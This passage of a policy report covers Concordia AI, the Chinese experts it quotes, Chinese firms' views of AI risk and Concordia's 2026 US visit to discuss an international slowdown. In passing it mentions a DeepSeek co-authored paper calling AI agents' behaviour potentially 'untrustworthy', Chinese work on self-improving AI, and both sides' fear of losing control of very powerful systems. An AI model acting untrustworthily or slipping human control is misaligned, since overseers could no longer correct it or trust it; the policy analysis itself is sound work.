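They are probably not typical, but they proved influential. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi were already among the Chinese figures best known abroad for worrying about advanced AI when they helped to build CnAISDA. Even so, Singer and colleagues call this concern a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which focuses mostly on development and competitiveness.

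Concordia is only partly responsible for the seniority of the people it quoted. ChinaTalk points out that a state-led system favours people with credentials and rank. A dean with a Turing Award, like Yao, can warn about extinction without risking his career. Many junior researchers may agree with him, or think he is exaggerating, but their views rarely appear in Concordia's reports or anyone else's.

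Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, gave a different impression in 2026, when he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating. According to The Korea Times, he said Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". This supports Chan's argument that Chinese companies, which have less computing power, think the most dangerous stage is far off.

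But not all companies agree with Xu. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, co-authored a paper that describes AI agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". The Korea Times also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further along than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, anyone who looks for Western terms will miss some of Chinese developers' work, including work that might be dangerous.

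Even the Chinese experts most interested in cooperation have their own view of the obstacles. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Olcott and colleagues that Amodei's slowdown essay had left Chinese safety experts worried and disappointed. Amodei had combined the proposal with tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which Xiao thought left less room for cooperation than they had expected. Participants on both sides of the September talks feared losing control of very powerful systems, so they disagreed mostly about who would have to slow down and who would stay ahead.

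### What Americans wanted to know in 2026

That question came up when Concordia visited the United States in autumn 2026. Tse and Ng briefed OpenAI employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to safety, and the organisation met technology companies in New York and Washington. It also took part in an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and in events around the UN General Assembly. Maxwell, who summarised a Politico report of 18 November, adds that Google DeepMind had joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

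Tse and Ng said the meetings covered Chinese research and safety concerns, and the possibility of coordinating an international slowdown. According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks and whether China would slow down if the United States did. The visit shows that people at leading American labs considered Concordia worth listening to, but it is little evidence of how much influence Concordia had in Beijing. The account of the meetings also comes mainly from Concordia's leaders.

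Concordia could help answer the question about companies, since it tests Chinese models and reads what their developers publish. Only the Chinese government could say whether it would slow down. Its Foreign Ministry had responded to the American executives' proposal in September by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Trump had also rejected a slowdown.
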